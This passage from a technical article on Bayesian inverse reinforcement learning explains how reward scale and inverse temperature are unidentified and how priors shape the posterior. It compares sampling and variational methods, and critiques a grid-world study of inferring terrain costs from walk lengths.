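With $u = \log\beta$, the other two logs must be $\log 0.2 - u$ and $\log 1 - u$, and the posterior along the ridge is proportional to

$$\exp\left\{-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[u^2 + (\log 0.2 - u)^2 + (\log 1 - u)^2\right]\right\}.$$

The sum of squares is smallest when $u$ is the average of 0, $\log 0.2$ and $\log 1$, which is $-0.536$. The MAP estimate is therefore $\beta = 0.585$, $w_t = 0.342$ and $w_c = 1.71$. A program would print these three numbers like any other estimates, although the data determined only two combinations of them.

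An observer who expected a more consistent traveller might centre the prior for $\log\beta$ on 2 instead of 0. This raises the average by $2/3$, and the MAP estimate becomes $\beta = 1.14$, $w_t = 0.176$ and $w_c = 0.88$. The inverse temperature nearly doubles and both weights nearly halve, although the data and the predictions stay the same.

Less visible choices also move the estimate. Hess stresses that independence is not a neutral assumption, because quantities that are independent in one way of writing a model are generally dependent in another. He is discussing how tastes vary across a population, but the same arithmetic applies to one observer's prior. If the observer puts independent standard normal priors on $\log\beta$, $\log w_c$ and the log of the ratio, the ratio's prior no longer matters once the data have determined the ratio, and the peak moves to $\beta = 1$. The peak also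 moves if the observer keeps the original prior but maximises the density of the parameters themselves instead of their logs.

| Prior and method | $\beta$ | $w_t$ | $w_c$ | $w_c/w_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal on $\log\beta$, $\log w_t$, $\log w_c$ | 0.585 | 0.342 | 1.71 | 5 |
| The same, with the mean of $\log\beta$ at 2 | 1.14 | 0.176 | 0.88 | 5 |
| Standard normal on $\log\beta$, $\log w_c$, $\log(w_c/w_t)$ | 1.00 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 5 |
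| First prior, peak taken over the parameters instead of their logs | 0.816 | 0.245 | 1.23 | 5 |

Reporting the posterior mean instead of the peak creates a different problem, because the mean does not reproduce the observed choices. Under the first prior, the posterior means are 0.69 for $\beta$, 0.40 for $w_t$ and 2.02 for $w_c$. The ratio of $w_c$ to $w_t$ is still 5, but $\beta w_c$ is now 1.40 instead of 1. Putting these means into the softmax formula predicts that the traveller takes the £1 offer 80 per cent of the time, when the data show 73. The error arises because the ridge is straight in the logarithms of the parameters but curved in the parameters, and the average of points on a curve generally lies off it. Averaging the predictions over the posterior avoids the error, since every point on the ridge predicts 73 per cent.

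Flat priors don't solve this problem. If the observer gives every value of the three logs the same weight, the posterior is constant along an infinitely long line, so its total is infinite and it isn't a probability distribution. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues used flat priors over all non-negative values for the weights on distance and travel time in their study of drivers in Fortaleza. This was possible because they had fixed the noise scale, so their two unknowns were like $\beta w_t$ and $\beta w_c$ here.

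From the training portion of 48,920 trips, they obtained posterior means of 13.67 for time and 0.00008 for distance, after adjusting the two features to comparable scales. Time clearly mattered far more to the drivers than distance. The ratio of the time weight to the distance weight is about 172,000 at the posterior means, but the distance weight is so close to its lower limit of zero that a tiny change in it would change the ratio enormously. The reverse ratio, which is practically zero, is a safer summary. The traveller's ratio is well determined partly because neither of her weights is near zero.

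### A narrower posterior with nothing learned about the scale

The likelihood is exactly flat along the ridge, yet in the limit of unlimited data the standard deviation of $\log\beta$ falls from 1 in the prior to 0.577 in the posterior. An observer who compared only these two numbers would probably conclude that the choices had revealed a good deal about $\beta$.

The posterior above is narrower than the prior on $\beta$ because its exponent has three squared terms, one from each of the priors on $\beta$, $w_t$ and $w_c$. Once the data establish that $\beta w_t = 0.2$, the prior on $w_t$ also gives a distribution for $\log \beta$, centred on $\log 0.2$ with a standard deviation of 1. The prior on $w_c$ gives a third in the same way. Combining three independent sources of equal precision divides the variance by three, so the standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{1/3} = 0.577$. All the information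 about the scale came from the prior, since the data only linked the parameters to each other.

The same narrowing was already present in the prior, before the traveller made any choices. Given products of 0.2 and 1, the prior distribution of $\log\beta$ is normal with mean $-0.536$ and standard deviation 0.577. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) states the general result that, given the identified part, no dataset changes the distribution of the unidentified part.

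| Quantity | Prior standard deviation | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| $\log\beta$ | 1 | 0.577 |
| $\log w_t$ | 1 | 0.577 |
| $\log w_c$ | 1 | 0.577 |
| $\log(\beta w_t)$ | 1.41 | 0 |
| $\log(\beta w_c)$ | 1.41 | 0 |
| $\log(w_c/w_t)$ | 1.41 | 0 |

After the first 200 choices, the standard deviation of $\log\beta$ has fallen to about 0.6, and further choices cannot bring it below 0.577. The standard deviation of the log ratio has fallen to roughly 0.1 and keeps shrinking as more choices are recorded. Adding data therefore reveals that only the second can keep shrinking, but a single fit may not.

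Adding features makes the traveller's consistency look more precisely measured, but only because each new weight adds a prior assumption. With eight weights instead of two, each with its own standard normal prior on the log, and enough data to determine all eight products, the posterior standard deviation of $\log\beta$ would be $1/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.33.

*Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter in the manual for the Bayesian computation program Stan, has a simpler case in which two parameters affect the data only through their sum. With 100 data points and a prior standard deviation of 10 on each parameter, the posterior standard deviation was 0.1 for the sum and 7.1 for each parameter. The second figure is close to $10/\sqrt{2}$, as expected from two sources of equal precision. The tutorial *Unidentified*, which uses a similar example from a textbook by Carlin and Louis, warns that an inexperienced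 user might report such summaries without realising that the data give no information about either parameter separately.

The narrow posterior can also exclude the truth, however long the observer watches. Under the first prior, the 95 per cent credible interval for $\beta$ runs from 0.19 to 1.81. A traveller with $\beta = 2$, $w_t = 0.1$ and $w_c = 0.5$ would make exactly the observed choices, but her inverse temperature lies outside that interval. Moving the prior mean of $\log\beta$ to 2 changes the interval to 0.37 to 3.53, which includes her value. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that this kind of exclusion is typical in large samples, and recommend reporting the full range of values the data allow alongside the credible interval.

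### An exactly optimal traveller

The ratio was easy to measure because the traveller was inconsistent. Suppose instead that she always takes the better route, and that she pays £1 to save 10 minutes but refuses to pay £3. The first choice means $10w_t$ is at least $w_c$, so the ratio $w_c/w_t$ is at most 10 minutes per pound. The second means $10w_t$ is at most $3w_c$, so the ratio is at least 3.3. Together, the two choices show that her time is worth between 10 and 30 pence a minute.

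This interval is a small example of the degeneracy described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The likelihood is 1 for every ratio inside it and 0 outside. Watching her accept the first offer and refuse the second another hundred times would not change the interval. A new offer at £2 would narrow it to 3.3–5 if she accepted and to 5–10 if she refused. With enough well-chosen prices, the observer could make the interval as narrow as they liked, but would still learn nothing about the scale of the weights.

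The softmax likelihood for these choices has no maximum, because for any ratio strictly inside the interval, increasing $\beta$ makes both choices more probable. Statisticians call this separation. A fitting program would push the products towards infinity, and the size of its estimates would depend on when it stopped.

A Bayesian observer gets a proper posterior for the ratio, but inside the interval it has the same shape as the prior. With standard normal priors on the logs of the two weights, the prior favours ratios near 1, so the density of the log ratio is 2.6 times as high at the lower end of the interval as at the upper end. The posterior median is 5.1 minutes per pound. The MAP estimate for the logs of the weights puts the ratio at the lower end, 3.3, where the traveller would be indifferent to the £3 offer she refused.

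A flat prior on the ratio would leave the posterior flat across the interval, but the observer must first choose whether to express the ratio in minutes per pound or pence per minute. If all values between 3.3 and 10 minutes per pound are equally probable, there is a 75 per cent chance that the traveller values her time at less than 20 pence a minute. If all values between 10 and 30 pence a minute are equally probable, the chance is 50 per cent.

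## Computing the whole surface

Each point of the traveller's likelihood took one line of arithmetic, because none of her choices affected the next. The commuter's likelihood takes far more work, because the probability of each turn depends on $Q^*$, which includes the value of every road that follows. To compute the surface's height at one pair of weights, the observer must first work out how a person with those weights would drive.

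The usual way to solve this planning problem is value iteration, which starts with a guess at $Q^*$, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation for $Q^*$, and repeats with the result until the values settle. With a discount factor of 0.95, each pass is guaranteed to remove only 5 per cent of the remaining error, so reducing the error a thousandfold can take 135 passes over every road at every junction. Each new pair of weights needs a new solution, so the computing time for mapping the surface depends mostly on how many planning problems the observer has to solve.

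### A grid

With two or three parameters, the observer can choose a range for each, lay a regular grid over those ranges and compute the likelihood at every point. Multiplying by the prior and dividing by the total gives the posterior. The method needs only bounds, can be split across several computers and involves no search that might stop too early. But each new parameter multiplies the amount of computation. With fifty values per parameter, the observer has to solve 2,500 planning problems for two parameters, 125,000 for three and more than 15 billion for six.

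The inverse temperature does not need its own axis, because the likelihood depends only on the product $\beta w$. If the agent plans with the plain maximum, the observer can solve the planning problem once for $w$ and multiply the Q-values by $k > 0$ to get those for $kw$. Covering the plane of two weights along a hundred directions then takes only a hundred planning problems. This shortcut fails if part of the reward has a fixed size, such as a set bonus for reaching work.

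The grid spacing must also be smaller than the narrowest feature of the surface. If the log fixes the ratio of the weights to within 1 per cent, a coarse grid can miss most of the ridge and show a few isolated peaks instead. Using the logarithms of the scale and the ratio as axes mostly avoids this problem, because a straight ridge through the origin then runs parallel to an axis.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

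For more parameters, the standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits points in proportion to their posterior probability. The simplest version proposes a small random move from the current reward. It always accepts a move to a more probable reward. It accepts a move to a less probable one with probability equal to the new reward's posterior divided by the current one's. The program needs only this ratio, so it never has to compute the total over all rewards. After enough steps, the visited points are a sample from the posterior, and a plot of one weight against another shows any ridge.

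Ramachandran and Amir brought this method to IRL in 2007 with PolicyWalk, an algorithm that gives each state its own reward and changes the rewards in small fixed steps. To avoid planning from scratch at every step, it stores the optimal policy for the current reward. Under a fixed policy, Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so the algorithm can compute them for the proposed reward without searching for a new policy. It then checks whether any state now has a better action than the one the stored policy takes. If none does, the stored policy is still optimal. Otherwise, a few rounds of policy improvement starting from the stored policy usually find the new optimal one.

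Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only as $N^2$ for $N$ states, provided the largest permitted reward shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy, so they argue that this condition is not really a restriction. But rescaling does change the posterior. With $\beta$ fixed, an agent with smaller rewards chooses more randomly, so the small rewards and the original ones predict different data. In the proof, the log of the posterior can vary by only a limited amount over the whole permitted range, however many states there are. The guarantee therefore covers gently sloping surfaces but not a long, narrow ridge.

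Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid the planning problem. Getting from a reward to its Q-values takes many passes, but getting back takes one:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The ValueWalk algorithm proposes a set of Q-values and computes the likelihood from them. It then uses the Bellman equation to find the reward, which it needs to compute the prior. The prior also needs a correction factor, because equal steps in Q-values are not equal steps in reward. If a soft maximum replaces the hard one in the Bellman equation, the whole calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the log posterior to propose points that are far away but still probable.

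The table gives the seconds per effective sample on square grid worlds. The effective number of samples is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the random walk, whose successive points resemble each other.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian moves | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |

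With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce a thousand effective samples, and ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods' posteriors on the nine-state grid and found no significant difference.

That small grid also shows what the samples add to a point estimate. The expert heads for the top right corner, where the episode ends and the true reward is 10. The samples include both positive and mildly negative rewards for this corner, because an expert might go there to collect a positive reward or to end the episode and avoid negative rewards elsewhere. In the samples, the corner's reward is negative only when other squares' rewards are negative too, a connection that a separate interval for each square would not show.

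### How a ridge defeats a sampler

MCMC eventually converges to the right posterior, but a ridge can make convergence very slow. Let $x$ and $y$ be the logarithms of the sizes of the commuter's two weights, measured from their posterior means. Suppose the posterior is a normal distribution that forms a ridge, with standard deviation 1 along its length, in the direction $(1,1)$, and 0.1 across it, in the direction $(1,-1)$. Moving along $(1,1)$ multiplies both weights by the same factor and so changes their scale, while moving along $(1,-1)$ changes their ratio.

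A random step much longer than 0.1 usually leaves the ridge, and the program rejects it. With steps of about 0.1, the walk needs on the order of a hundred accepted moves to cover a distance of 1, because it keeps doubling back. Gibbs sampling, which updates one parameter at a time, also moves slowly along the ridge, because $x$ can vary by only about 0.14 once $y$ is fixed. Successive values of $x$ then have a correlation of 0.96, so it takes 50 rounds of updates to gain as much information as one independent draw, or 5,000 rounds on a ridge ten times as long.

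This failure is easy to miss because a run that stops early has explored only a short piece of the ridge, so its samples look like those from a well-identified parameter. If the ridge is perfectly flat and no prior limits it, the walk wanders along it forever.

Singh and colleagues dealt with the problem by building the known symmetry into the sampler. In their probit model, the probability of a choice is an integral with no simple formula. They start from data augmentation, a standard method that treats the noisy values the agent compares as extra unknowns and alternates between two draws. It first draws noisy values given the state values $V$, with each chosen action having the highest value. It then draws a new $V$ given those noisy values, much as in a linear regression. The noisy values lie close to what the old $V$ predicts, and the new $V$ has to fit them, so neither can change its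 scale or level by much in one round.

Their parameter-expanded sampler adds moves along the symmetry. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw the noisy values $w_t$ for each observed choice, given the current $V$, as before.
2. Draw a random scale $z_1$ and a random shift $z_2$, and replace every $w_t$ by $w'_t = \sqrt{z_1}\,(w_t + z_2)$. The largest value stays the largest, so the new values still agree with every observed choice.
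3. Given the $w'_t$, draw a new $V$, a new $z_1$ and a new $z_2$ together.
4. Undo the transformation with the new scale and shift, setting $w_t = w'_t/\sqrt{z_1} - z_2$.

The scale and shift that the program removes in step 4 generally differ from those it applied in step 2. A single round can therefore rescale or shift the noisy values and $V$ together, which would take the plain sampler many small steps. The extra draws add little computation, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are only two numbers.

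The expansion's extra moves help the sampler explore what remains uncertain after normalisation, but they do not change the posterior or identify the scale of the reward. Singh and colleagues had already normalised the model by fixing the noise variance at 1 and requiring the state values to add up to zero.

Singh and colleagues tested both samplers on simulated agents with seven states and three actions. With 20 observed choices, the expanded sampler's successive draws were much less correlated than the plain sampler's. With 50 choices and priors that put no limits on the values, the plain sampler failed to converge. It estimated the seventh state's mean value at $-3.56$, while three versions of the expanded sampler (with scaling, with shifting and with both) all gave about $-8.4$, even though they started much further from the answer, with every value at 100 instead of 10. Shifting helped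 more than scaling in this example. A theorem guarantees that the expanded sampler is at least as efficient as the plain one if the program draws the noisy values exactly. They drew these values approximately, so the evidence for their version comes from the simulations.

### A surrogate for an expensive likelihood

Even an efficient sampler needs thousands of likelihood evaluations. When each one takes minutes or hours, the observer can compute the likelihood at a few hundred points and fit a surrogate to them, a function that is much faster to evaluate. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. It predicts the log-likelihood at every other point, with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the computed points. The observer then chooses the next points to compute by Bayesian optimisation, which favours places where the predicted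 likelihood is high or very uncertain.

They used 200 evaluations for two reward parameters, 600 for three, and 1,000 for a three-parameter model of people searching computer menus. For each evaluation of the menu model, a program learned a policy by trial and error over 5 million simulated sessions. A grid with 50 values per parameter would have needed 125,000 evaluations for that model. The method needs fewer evaluations mainly because of where it places the points, since an even grid of 200 points over two parameters would be only about 14 by 14. It requires bounds on the parameters and a reasonably smooth surface, and it can still miss a ridge much narrower than the gaps between the computed points.

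When Kangasrääsiö and Kaski sampled from the surrogate's predicted heights alone, ignoring its uncertainty, the likelihood often came out unrealistically narrow. They got better results by drawing a whole function from the Gaussian process at each step of the random walk and comparing the two heights on that function. The resulting surface is wider, but part of its width comes from the limited number of evaluations and would disappear with more computing, even with the same data.

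*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids planning during sampling by learning the likelihood from other agents whose rewards are already known. In its medical example, these agents are clinicians who have written down their treatment goals. To evaluate a candidate reward for a new clinician, the method uses what clinicians with similar rewards did in similar situations, giving the closest cases the most weight. The bandwidth determines how quickly the weight falls with distance, and a large bandwidth smooths the surface. Mandyam and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the set of rewards equivalent to the true one, so a flat ridge of equivalent rewards correctly remains in the posterior.

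### When the observer can only simulate

The likelihood is even harder to compute when the observer sees only part of the behaviour. If the commuter's log records how long each journey took but not her turns, the exact likelihood is a sum over every route she might have driven, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length.

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) studied an extreme case, in which a robot infers a person's reward from a single snapshot of a room. They derived a sampler for the posterior, found it "relatively noisy and slow", and reported a point estimate instead. In one of their test rooms, a battery is missing and a toy train is still running. The person may want the train to run or may dislike having batteries around, and they note that the snapshot gives little evidence for one over the other. Their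 point estimate assigns the person both preferences. Samples from the posterior could have shown that either preference alone could explain the snapshot.

Simulation offers a way round the sum. If the observer knows the probability of a recorded summary given a full route, they can simulate, say, 1,000 routes for each candidate reward and average that probability over them. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) needs even less, because it requires only a program that produces artificial data. For a candidate $\theta$, the observer solves the planning problem, simulates a set of journeys and calculates the discrepancy $d_\theta$, a number that measures how far the simulated data are from the real data. The approximate likelihood is the probability that the discrepancy is no larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

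$$\tilde L_\varepsilon(\theta) = P(d_\theta \le \varepsilon \mid \theta).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ and a discrepancy that is zero only for identical data, this would be the exact likelihood. But simulated data almost never match the real data exactly, so the observer has to accept close matches, which widen the surface.

Suppose the observer wants to infer the average journey time that the commuter's weights produce. Her recorded average has a standard error of 1 minute, and the observer uses a flat prior. The exact posterior then has a standard deviation of 1 minute. If the observer instead accepts every simulated average within a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ minutes of the recorded one, the posterior variance becomes $1 + \varepsilon^2/3$. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the standard deviation is 2 minutes, twice the exact value. Recording a hundred times as many mornings would reduce the standard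 error to 0.1 minutes, but the posterior's standard deviation would only fall to 1.7 minutes, because nearly all of it would then come from the tolerance.

Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 in the original example removes almost all the extra width, but even at the true value only 8 per cent of simulations would then pass, compared with 99.7 per cent at $\varepsilon = 3$. If repeating the analysis with a smaller tolerance narrows the surface, the data determine the parameter better than the first run suggested. The tolerance distorts the surface most where the data are most informative. On a ridge, it can make a precisely known ratio look vague while barely changing the scale, which was already vague.

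Kangasrääsiö and Kaski combine ABC with their Gaussian process, which predicts the discrepancy at $\theta$ with mean $\mu(\theta)$ and standard deviation $s(\theta)$. The approximate likelihood is then

$$\tilde L_\varepsilon(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon - \mu(\theta)}{s(\theta)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They set $\varepsilon$ to the smallest predicted discrepancy, on the grounds that the model cannot do better. The formula then gives exactly one half at the best-fitting point, whatever the data and however badly the model fits. How steeply the surface falls away from that point depends on $s(\theta)$, so noisy simulations or too few evaluations widen it as well.

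### Laplace and mean-field approximations

If sampling is too slow, the observer can approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution at the MAP estimate and takes its covariance from the curvature of the log posterior there. For a handful of parameters, this adds perhaps a few dozen evaluations to the search for the peak. A ridge shows up as a direction with almost no curvature, and therefore a very large variance. If the ridge is perfectly flat, the calculation fails, which is at least a clear warning. The approximation fits a straight ridge well but a bent one poorly, so it works better for the logarithms of the traveller's parameters than for the parameters themselves.

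Variational inference approximates the posterior by optimisation. The observer chooses a family of distributions and searches it for the member $q$ closest to the posterior $p$, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are the same. The method can handle thousands of parameters, but the result can only have shapes that the family allows. The simplest choice is a mean-field family, which treats all parameters as independent.

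Independence is exactly what a ridge violates. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.01, the covariance matrix of the two log weights and its inverse are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & 0.495 \\ 0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & -49.5 \\ -49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each log weight has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.505} = 0.71$. Now fit two independent normal distributions with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. Apart from a constant, the divergence is

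$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[50.5\,(v_1 + v_2) - \log v_1 - \log v_2\right],$$

which is smallest when both variances are $1/50.5$. The reported standard deviation is therefore 0.14. This is how much one log weight can vary when the other is held still, whereas the observer wanted to know how much it can vary when both are unknown.

| Standard deviation or correlation | True posterior | Mean-field fit |
|---|---|---|
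| Each log weight | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Correlation between them | 0.98 | 0 |
| Scale (average of the two log weights) | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Log ratio (difference between them) | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The fit makes the scale look seven times as certain as it is and the ratio somewhat less certain. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the data had determined both weights well and the scale best of all. If the variance along the ridge grew from 1 to infinity, so that the scale was completely unidentified, the mean-field standard deviation would still be 0.14.

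This happens because the divergence heavily penalises $q$ for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. To avoid the empty regions on either side of a diagonal ridge, an upright ellipse must shrink to fit the ridge's width. A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, as programs often do to save memory, gives the same 0.14. In this example, the observer could avoid the error by using the log scale and log ratio as parameters, because they are independent. In a large model, though, the observer may not know where the ridges are.

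### Variational inference that keeps the correlations

In 2021, Chan and van der Schaar published AVRIL, a variational method fast enough for larger IRL problems. It learns a mean and a variance for each reward but only a single estimate of the Q-values. A penalty ties the rewards to that estimate, which leaves out most of the uncertainty about how the expert plans. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls AVRIL's uncertainty estimates unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request next, and uses PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead.

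*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) keeps the speed of optimisation but fits a joint distribution to the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues train a neural network that gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space. The closer two positions are, the more strongly their Q-values are correlated. They model these correlations because adding a constant to every Q-value in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and because the equation for $Q^*$ links values along a route. As in ValueWalk, the rewards follow from the Q-values in one step. That step includes a maximum over uncertain values, which is not normally distributed even when the values are. The method therefore replaces the maximum with a normal distribution that approximates its mean and variance.

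The tests used 100 random 64-state grid worlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps, and took 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior. In the table, the distance measures how far probability would have to move, on average, to turn one posterior into the other. The return is 0 for random behaviour and 100 for optimal behaviour.

| Measure | ValueWalk | Q-based | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
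| Distance from the reference posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

AVRIL did this badly even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned its penalty on separate grid worlds to match the reference as closely as possible. In a nine-state example, AVRIL gave five rewards standard deviations below 0.2 when they should have been between 40 and 64. A stronger penalty shrank eight of the nine standard deviations to almost zero, and a weaker one left the posterior nearly the same as the prior. The width of AVRIL's posterior therefore depends more on the penalty than on the data.

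The Q-based method took 2 to 15 minutes per run on a single processor core, including runs on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. On Lunar Lander and two other control tasks, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, mostly on a graphics processor, and AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. The machines and settings differed, but the Q-based method is much closer to AVRIL in running time and to ValueWalk in the uncertainty it keeps. It also learned from the raw screen images of two Atari games, taking about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders.

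The fitted distribution still leaves out some of the uncertainty because it is normal, so it cannot represent a curved ridge or a skewed posterior. When Bajgar and colleagues planned for the worst tenth of possible rewards, the Q-based policy's return in those cases was 49.7, compared with 62.1 for ValueWalk's. This suggests that the Q-based posterior is less accurate at its extremes than at its centre. In continuous environments, the researcher also has to choose how much weight to give the prior during training, which affects the width of the resulting posterior.

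The grid-world tests also favoured the method by giving it the same prior and inverse temperature $\beta$ that had generated the data. Bajgar and colleagues leave inferring $\beta$ to future work. A wrong value would rescale the inferred rewards, and the width of the posterior would not reveal the mistake.

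## Reading the surface: the grid-world and menu-search studies

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Incomplete Observation Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) simulates an agent walking from the edge of a square grid to its centre. The paper is an earlier version of the summary-data paper published in a journal in 2018. As with the commuter whose log records only journey times, the observer learned little about each walk, only where it began and how many steps it took. From this, the observer had to infer how much the agent disliked two or three kinds of terrain. In slides for a 2018 talk, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski say that parameter uncertainty is likely to be large when the observer sees so little. In the example they plotted, the data determined the ratio of two weights well but left their scale uncertain.

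### Counting steps across a grid

For each kind of terrain, a program laid straight walls at random, one for every cell of the grid's width. The agent could cross these walls, at a cost. With two kinds of terrain, the reward for entering a cell was

$$R(s) = \theta_1\phi_1(s) + \theta_2\phi_2(s) - 0.05,$$

where $\phi_i(s)$ is 1 if the cell contains terrain $i$ and 0 otherwise. The observer knew that each weight lay between −1 and 0. The true weights were −0.33 and −0.67 with two terrains, and −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75 with three. Reaching the centre earned a large reward and ended the walk. The agent followed the best policy that a learning program could find, but 5 per cent of its moves failed and sent it to a random neighbouring cell, so walks from the same start varied in length.

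Kangasrääsiö and Kaski computed the likelihood in the three ways described in the previous section. The exact version has to include every possible path. Each move can lead to as many as four cells, so a 12-step walk can have up to $4^{12}$, or about 17 million, paths. They therefore used this version only on grids 9 and 11 cells wide and dropped walks of more than 12 steps, which left 97 and 93 per cent of the data. In the Monte Carlo version, which averages over simulated walks, they added a small constant for each observed walk, because otherwise a single walk that no simulation matched would make the whole product zero. The third version, ABC, used the logarithm of the error in predicted walk lengths as the discrepancy.

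Over 30 repetitions, the three methods did not differ significantly in how close they came to the true weights or how well they predicted new walks. All of them beat a random guess. The two approximations also worked on grids too large for the exact method.

### Scoring the mean instead of the peak

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski measured accuracy as the distance from the true weights to the mean of the likelihood. They used the mean rather than the peak because some likelihoods were broad and the mean had been more robust in early trials. When a likelihood has a nearly flat ridge, small computational errors can move its peak a long way.

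Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) had scored each method's peak in a short workshop paper on the same work, *Modelling Human Decision-making based on Aggregate Observation Data*. ABC came closer to the true weights than the exact likelihood did, which is odd for an approximation. They suspected that matching the overall pattern of walks was more robust than matching individual transitions. The advantage disappeared once they scored the mean instead, so it may have had more to do with where each method's peak fell.

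The posterior mean can match the true weights here even when the data contain no information about their scale. Suppose the walks had fixed the ratio of the two weights at 2 but revealed nothing about their scale. The likelihood would then be constant over a very thin triangle, with its tip at the origin and its far side at $(-0.5, -1)$, where the second weight reaches its limit. The centroid of a triangle lies two-thirds of the way from the tip to the middle of the opposite side, here at $(-0.33, -0.67)$, which are the true weights. With three terrains, the triangle becomes a thin pyramid whose centroid lies three-quarters of the way to $(-0.33, -0.67, -1)$, at $(-0.25, -0.5, -0.75)$, which again matches the true weights.

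The coincidence arises because Kangasrääsiö and Kaski spaced the true weights evenly across the permitted range. Because of it, a method that learned only the ratios could get a perfect score, so a small error in the mean is no evidence that the walks determined the scale. Beating a random guess isn't strong evidence either, since an observer who ignored the data and always answered $(-0.5, -0.5)$ would have about half the typical error of a random guess.

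### Whether anything anchors the scale

The plotted surface is better evidence than the score, but the ridge on it could have two causes. The scale might be structurally unidentified, as it was for the traveller with an unknown inverse temperature, or the walks might contain only a little information about it.

Doubling every part of the reward, including the step cost and the prize at the centre, would not change how an optimal agent walks. But the observer in this study already knows the step cost and the prize, so these can fix the scale of the unknown terrain weights. An agent with smaller terrain weights crosses more terrain to save steps, which changes the lengths of its walks. The appendix gives the step cost as 0.05, and the paper calls the prize "large positive" without giving a number.

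The anchor is weak. If we ignore discounting and failed moves, each extra step costs 0.05, and a detour between two cells of a square grid always adds an even number of steps, so the shortest detour costs 0.10. An agent that loses 0.33 by crossing a cell of the first terrain will take up to six extra steps, at a cost of 0.30, to avoid it. An agent that loses half as much will take only two. To distinguish these agents, the observer needs places where the shortest way round takes four or six extra steps. There may be few such places on the smaller grid, where the centre is only four to eight steps from the edge. The limit of 12 steps also excludes some of the longer detours. An agent that starts in a corner, eight steps from the centre, and makes a six-step detour takes 14 steps, so its walk would not be in the data.

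Choices between the two terrains depend much more on the ratio. Suppose one route crosses two swamp cells, and another crosses one mountain cell and is two steps longer. The agent takes the swamp route if

$$2|\theta_1| < |\theta_2| + 0.10.$$

With the true weights, the two sides are 0.66 and 0.77, so the agent crosses the swamp. Halving both weights gives 0.33 and 0.435, so the agent still crosses the swamp. If both weights were −0.5, the two sides would be 1.0 and 0.6, and the agent would cross the mountain. The step cost is small compared with the terrain costs, so the line that separates the two choices passes close to the origin. Several such lines enclose a narrow wedge of possible weights, which looks like a ridge on a plot.

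The prize matters too, because the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. If the prize were worth 10, the agent would lose about 0.18 by reaching it after ten steps instead of eight, which is more than the penalty for the two extra steps. A large prize therefore makes delay matter more, so short detours reveal more about the scale.

So the scale in this study is weakly identified, and there is no exact symmetry. But the likelihood is flat between thresholds, as it is for the exactly optimal traveller, so more walks on the same grid would help only up to a point. After that, the observer would need walks on a different grid.

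The surface from the exact likelihood also has the ridge, so ABC did not create it. But all three surfaces come from a Gaussian process fitted to 200 points, followed by sampling and smoothing, and these steps may have widened them. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also judged the ratio and the scale by eye. They could have computed an interval for each from the thousands of samples they had already drawn, using the ratio and the sum of the weights in each sample.

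The paper calls the plot a representative example, but the likelihood does not always have this shape. The appendix shows one likelihood that is narrow in both directions, so the walks determine both weights, and another that is wide in both, so they determine neither. The earlier version of the paper also shows an oblong one, in which one weight is well determined and the other is not. That could happen if few of the walks went near the second terrain. Separate intervals for the two weights would capture everything important in the oblong case, but on the diagonal ridge they would hide the fact that the ratio is well determined. The paper does not report how many of the 30 repetitions gave each shape.

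### Fitting menu-search times

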